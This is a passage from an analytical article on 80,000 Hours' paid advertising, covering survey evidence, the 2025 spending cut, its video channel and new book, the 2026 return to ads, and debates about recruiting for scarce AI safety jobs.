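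The share of respondents naming 80,000 Hours as important rose by only one percentage point while its newsletter list doubled. A reader of the 2022 results had expected Open Philanthropy's spending on growth, including 80,000 Hours' marketing, to change where new people came from. The small rise is weak evidence that the marketing made little difference, because many respondents had joined long before 2022, and the share would also stay level if marketing brought in more people while other routes grew just as fast. Respondents could also choose several influences, so someone who came through a friend and later used the job board could count the same as someone who came through an ad.

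80,000 Hours also helps recruit survey respondents, which makes its share look larger. Without the respondents it referred in 2024, its share falls from 59% to 53%.

Sleegers and Moss also looked at how people who first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours had found the organization. In 2022, the largest group had found it through their own searches, for example for "ethical careers", and far fewer mentioned advertisements. Sleegers and Moss acknowledged that some of the searches may have led to Google ads. By 2024, about half of these people had still found 80,000 Hours without any active promotion. The other half cannot all be credited to the paid marketing, because the researchers also counted talks and podcast appearances as active promotion.

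Open Philanthropy ran a second, larger survey in 2023, but there is no public version. 80,000 Hours reports one result on its donations page, which Open Philanthropy shared with it. The proportion of respondents whose careers 80,000 Hours had positively influenced was similar in 2020–2022 to what it had been before. In December 2023, 80,000 Hours staff had also written that Open Philanthropy thought the number of people was larger. This suggests that 80,000 Hours as a whole remained influential, but most of the period came before the large marketing budget. Plan changes usually take a year or more, so most people who first saw an ad in late 2022 would have changed their plans, if at all, after 2022.

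## 2025 and 2026: the cut in paid advertising and the dispute over recruiting for AI safety

In early 2025, 80,000 Hours still expected to expand its advertising. Open Philanthropy recommended a further $2.7 million in February. That spring, 80,000 Hours took applications until 11 May for an "engagement specialist" to help spend about $3 million a year. The recruit might spend more than $5 million over the next couple of years. 80,000 Hours named YouTube sponsorships and digital ads as its most effective ways of increasing engagement.

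In the same quarter, 80,000 Hours staff did an internal analysis, and the organization announced the result in September. It had spent $4.8 million on ads and sponsorships in two and a half years and had concluded that they were not attracting its most promising users as cheaply as it wanted. It planned to cut its marketing spending from about $3 million a year to about $1 million. It kept the book giveaway because it said the finding did not apply there.

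The cut nearly ended paid advertising. If a book still cost about $23, as in 2022, the 32,312 books sent in 2024 cost about $740,000. A giveaway of that size would leave roughly $260,000 a year for everything else, while ads and sponsorships had been costing about $1.9 million.

80,000 Hours published the budgets and the conclusion, but not the analysis. It did not say how it decided who was promising, how many such people the ads found, what each one cost, or how much it would have been willing to pay. It also gave no separate results for ads and sponsorships, and no figures showing that the books did better. Outsiders therefore cannot tell by how much the ads missed the bar.

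In the same announcement, 80,000 Hours wrote that the results of its paid marketing had "met or exceeded our expectations on average". The two statements can both be true if the expectations were about newsletter sign-ups, whose cost had stayed roughly level. Career changes take much longer, so by spring 2025 staff could only just have begun to see what the people reached in late 2022 and early 2023 had done. The standard for a good result may also have changed. 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus to AI that same spring, and a reader likely to work in global health would have looked less promising afterwards. It did not say whether this affected the analysis. It warned that it had kept the review short, and that this made the review more positive than it would otherwise have been.

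Forristal gave a fuller explanation in late 2025, when a digital marketer complained on the EA Forum that effective altruism organisations neglect digital marketing. She gave three reasons why 80,000 Hours did not invest more in it. First, her team was too small to plan and run more campaigns, and she had failed to hire anyone in 2024 despite spending hundreds of hours trying. Second, it took years to learn whether people had changed careers. Third, there was evidence that digital marketing was "perhaps less likely" than other channels to find the people who would most value the advice.

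Only the last of these is a reason to doubt the ads themselves. It was also the least surprising, since Forristal had reported lower inclination among these readers in early 2023. The analysis seems to have added a judgement that the drop was too large for the ads to be worth their price.

### AI, videos and a bookshop edition

In April 2025, 80,000 Hours announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. It thought AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, and that people could still influence how it went because laws and norms were not yet in place. Staff had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but they would now publish almost nothing new on unrelated topics and set a higher bar for listing jobs in other fields.

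For marketing, 80,000 Hours said it would put more into content that people find without an ad, starting with video. It had decided in mid-2024, a year before the cut, to set up a video programme. In July 2025 it launched AI in Context, a YouTube channel about AI risk. The first video was about AI 2027, a scenario in which AI rapidly overtakes human abilities. The second, in October, was about an incident in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Chana Messinger, who runs the programme, published the results that December. Her team had expected the first video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views.

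| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| Cost per equivalent hour of reading | $0.33 to $33 | $1.17 to $117 |

The last row applies Messinger's estimate that an hour of watching is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour spent reading the website. At 1/3, the videos are far cheaper than the roughly $49 of marketing spent per extra website hour in 2022. At 1/300, the first video is still somewhat cheaper, but the second costs more than twice as much.

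The range is so wide because nobody knows who is watching. Messinger wrote that viewers are much less likely than website readers to belong to the target audience, but also less likely to have found 80,000 Hours otherwise. Forristal had said much the same of people who arrived through ads. When a reader asked what the videos were meant to achieve, Messinger answered that the team had not settled on a final measure and did not know how much impact it was having. Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch ranked AI safety channels by multiplying watch time by ratings for the audience and the message. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* raises a similar objection to their ranking, arguing that watch time is the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act.

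The earlier marketing also helped the new channel. 80,000 Hours promoted the first video to the 500,000 people on its newsletter list, and many of the earliest viewers came from that list. An analysis of how many promising people were found through the ads could easily leave out this kind of benefit.

The other large project was a new edition of the career guide, which Penguin Random House published in late May 2026. 80,000 Hours wrote that about 60,000 people had read its self-published 2017 book, and that Penguin hoped for about 200,000 readers within two years. It also cited surveys suggesting that more than 95% of college graduates had never heard of the organisation. Penguin's *80,000 Hours* page calls the book an instant Sunday Times bestseller, which shows that it sold well in its first weeks but not how many people have read it. Despite the organisation's new focus, the book is still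 a general introduction to choosing a career with impact, with two added chapters on AI.

### Paid marketing returns

The cut in advertising was short-lived. In the second half of 2025, 80,000 Hours formed a paid marketing and design team and hired an outreach coordinator for it. In May 2026, it advertised for someone to run its digital ads (*Open position: Marketer*, 2026). The team had a yearly budget of around $2 million and was sponsoring large YouTube channels such as Kurzgesagt and Veritasium. It aimed "to scale quickly over the next few years". The new marketer would control hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, or millions if they could find good uses for the money.

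The 2026 budget is twice the $1 million planned eight months earlier, and the real increase may be larger. 80,000 Hours wrote that it had spent around $2 million a year on ads, sponsorships and other marketing since 2022. Its accounts show about $2.8 million a year, so the lower figure probably excludes the books it gave away. If the 2026 budget also excludes them, paid marketing was back at about its old level. But part of the money may have been for the book launch, and actual spending may differ from the budget.

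80,000 Hours did not explain in the job advertisement what had changed since the analysis. It wanted the marketer to check whether the results that advertising platforms reported matched what people later did, and to make staff more confident that they were reaching the right audience. These are sensible responses to the 2025 finding, but they suggest that the problem was still unsolved when the budget went up.

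No later review settles the matter. 80,000 Hours now publishes an update every six months, but in September 2026 the latest entry on its *Organisational reviews* page was still for the second half of 2025.

### Many applicants, few jobs

Few outsiders have criticised the ads specifically. Commenters on the EA Forum post announcing the cut asked about 80,000 Hours' costs per hour and legal structure, but did not mention the cut. The wider dispute is about encouraging more people, through paid marketing and other means, to seek jobs in AI safety and related fields when those jobs are already hard to get.

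In *80,000 Hours says we need more people* (2026), a forum user named Nicolae tried to reconcile the organisation's "arguments (and marketing)" with the job market. Each new role on its job board seemed to attract hundreds of applicants, many with elite credentials. Nicolae asked why employers did not create more jobs if the problems were urgent and they had money. Nicolae also wrote that if only a few people would ever be paid to work on these problems while everyone else donated or volunteered, 80,000 Hours should say so plainly.

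Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, gave two explanations. The first is that applicants with excellent credentials often lack the particular skills a role needs, or familiarity with AI safety or effective altruism. The second is that organisations can lack the managers to take on more staff, even when more people are needed to work on a problem, because coordinating a larger staff is very difficult. Barnes added that competition is fiercest for jobs at effective altruism organisations, and that many valuable jobs are elsewhere.

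Nicolae replied that an employer with 300 good applicants can wait for the one who needs no training, whereas technology companies that urgently needed staff during the pandemic hired people who were not perfect fits and trained them. Nicolae argued that if management was the real shortage, funders should pay for managers and training.

Barnes's explanation accounts for why employers and applicants describe the same market so differently, but it gives little support to broad advertising. If the shortage is of experienced managers and people who already know the field, an ad that brings in thousands of beginners mostly adds to the number of people turned down. It helps only if a few of them are exceptional or if they gain the missing experience over several years. 80,000 Hours has always relied on exceptional cases for most of its impact, but it had just found in its own analysis that the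 ads were an expensive way to find them.

Another commenter in the thread came closest to criticising advertising itself, with the example of a restaurant that promotes its jackfruit tacos all over the city and runs out after fifty customers. People who crossed town for nothing may never come back, however good the tacos are. The commenter accepted the advertising but wanted the restaurant to say how many tacos it had. One reader objected that telling people how scarce the jobs were would deter some of the rare people employers need. Another, who had small children and a demanding job and had not been to a top college, wanted to be told, because applying would be pointless if recent graduates of elite colleges could fill every post.

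Siobhan Ball had made a similar complaint in *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* (2025), after applying for about 25 roles. Each had attracted hundreds of candidates, and one had attracted more than 1,200. Ball suspected that repeated calls to consider a career with impact had brought in many of the applicants, and thought this marketing could start to look "pyramid-schemey".

Forristal doubted that the whole market looked like this. The job board listed 715 jobs at the time, and she estimated that 5,000 to 10,000 people consider themselves effective altruists, too few to supply hundreds of applicants for every job. Ball answered that most applicants need not be effective altruists. Forristal had no data on how many people applied for the jobs on the board. Her five hiring rounds at 80,000 Hours had each drawn between 91 and 137 applicants.

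The number of applicants is a poor guide to competition. One commenter was sure that at least 800 of the 1,200 applications had been nonsense or very low effort. A staff member at Animal Advocacy Careers, which does similar work for animal welfare, reported that employers had to readvertise 18% of the highest-impact roles, compared with 2.5% of the others. In that field, at least, employers struggle to fill important roles while good candidates don't get hired.

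Newcomers to AI safety also face heavy competition. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet 2,000 to 2,500 people are expected to complete one in 2026. Experienced people find it hard to enter the field too. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that 13 people with an average of 15 years' professional experience called the move into AI safety the most complicated of their careers. The group is small, but if the field lacks managers, it should be making room for people like them.

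80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations about its job board and got usable answers from 45. Applicants from the board made up about 21% of these organisations' top candidates, and the median satisfaction score was 8 out of 10, the same as in 2024. But the number of weaker candidates from the board had risen. This fits the complaint that employers receive more applications without a matching gain in good ones. It does not show that the ads caused the increase, because 80,000 Hours cut back its marketing during 2025 and did not report how the weaker candidates had heard of the board.

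The 2025 finding could count for or against the ads in this dispute. People who are less interested in changing career may never apply for these jobs, in which case the ads added few applicants. If they do apply, they are more likely than other readers to be turned down. In its strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) points out that an extra user costs most of its programmes almost nothing, so it loses little by attracting people outside its target audience. That is true of its own budget, but the critics are concerned about the time of applicants and of the employers who read their applications.

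### Objections to mass media and to the focus on AI

In December 2025, Forristal argued in *Bella's Quick takes* that effective altruists were losing the competition for attention by refusing to take part, and that their calm, dry style suited the internet of the early 2010s. The replies contain the clearest objections to recruiting through mass media.

One commenter, Kestrel, wrote that effective altruism attracts people who dislike being marketed to, and that some of its best contributors might leave if it adopted standard marketing methods. Kestrel made an exception for AI safety, but wrote that marketing was working so well there that it made them uneasy, without saying why. Another reader mentioned the "fidelity model", the view that complicated ideas should spread only through channels that keep them intact, even if that is slower. Yarrow Bouchard thought that short videos and posts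 were a waste of money, but that long, carefully made videos could be worth the effort.

Forristal had helped to start AI in Context, which makes videos of that kind, and a half-hour documentary has more room for qualifications than an ad. A marketer called Gergo replied that a short clip can lead people to longer material, and reported occasionally meeting people who had first seen an 80,000 Hours ad and were "now doing impressive things". Gergo also admitted that nobody yet knew how to attract the most talent per dollar, and that one group had only just begun comparing the long-term results of ads on different platforms.

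When 80,000 Hours announced its turn to AI on the EA Forum, a commenter named Rocky asked it to launch the AI work under another name and keep the general service. Rocky argued that a smaller organisation would find it very hard to reproduce thirteen years of refinement, trust and search rankings, and that the old 80,000 Hours could help people who did not share its view of AI. A staff member replied that they had considered a separate website and might still build one, but that the existing site did not reflect how urgent they thought AI was. The staff member conceded that a narrower focus might lose some of the traditional audience, which could even reduce the organisation's impact on AI.

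This matters more for people who come through ads than for people who seek out the organisation. Someone who orders a free book about finding a fulfilling career has not asked to be persuaded to work on AI. Sending them a general guide while focusing everything else on AI could be a fair introduction or a bait and switch, depending on how openly 80,000 Hours states its priorities. Its 2026 strategy states them openly, near the top of the page, but a new subscriber may not read it.

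Some of those who follow the advice will consider jobs at AI companies. In the same announcement, 80,000 Hours said that staff at these companies could do a lot of accidental harm, and that it was especially important for people in such roles to keep applying the ideas of effective altruism. Ads mostly reach people who have never encountered those ideas. The risk is therefore greater for recruits who move quickly from an ad to a job than for those who first spend a year or two reading and talking to advisers.

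### The case for more marketing

The marketer whose complaint Forristal answered in late 2025 thought that effective altruism organisations were four or five years behind in digital marketing. By a rough count, 70% to 90% of their marketing jobs were in communications, and only 10% to 20% involved finding new people and measuring what they did next. The marketer had been applying for the second kind of job and admitted being biased.

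The most detailed example on this side comes from Consultants for Impact, which helps management consultants move into careers that do more good. In late 2024 it hired an agency, Effct.org, to advertise on Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn to people who worked at consulting firms. The agency began with jokes about consulting, then offered material such as a free guide to giving, and told the stories of consultants who had changed careers. It reported that by the end of 2025 the campaign had brought in more than 11,000 newsletter subscribers and at least 212 applications for career advice, compared with 18 applications from social media the year before.

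The agency asked readers to be sceptical of its account, but left out most of the information they would need to judge it. It did not publish the cost, saying only that it charged much less than a full-time marketer would. Consultants for Impact scored the applicants, but the scores and the number of applicants who later changed careers are not public.

Effct.org could show its ads to people at particular firms, many of whom would already have run projects and managed staff, whereas the sponsor of a popular science channel pays to reach everyone who watches it. If AI safety organisations are short of managers, a campaign like Effct.org's is easier to defend than one that reaches millions of students. But the newcomers would still be unfamiliar with the field, which Barnes had given as a reason why strong candidates are turned down.

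In 2016, the agency's founder was between careers when he saw a Facebook ad for 80,000 Hours and took the organisation's careers quiz, which suggested entrepreneurship and marketing. He started Effct.org the following year, and the agency ran its campaign for Consultants for Impact seven years later.
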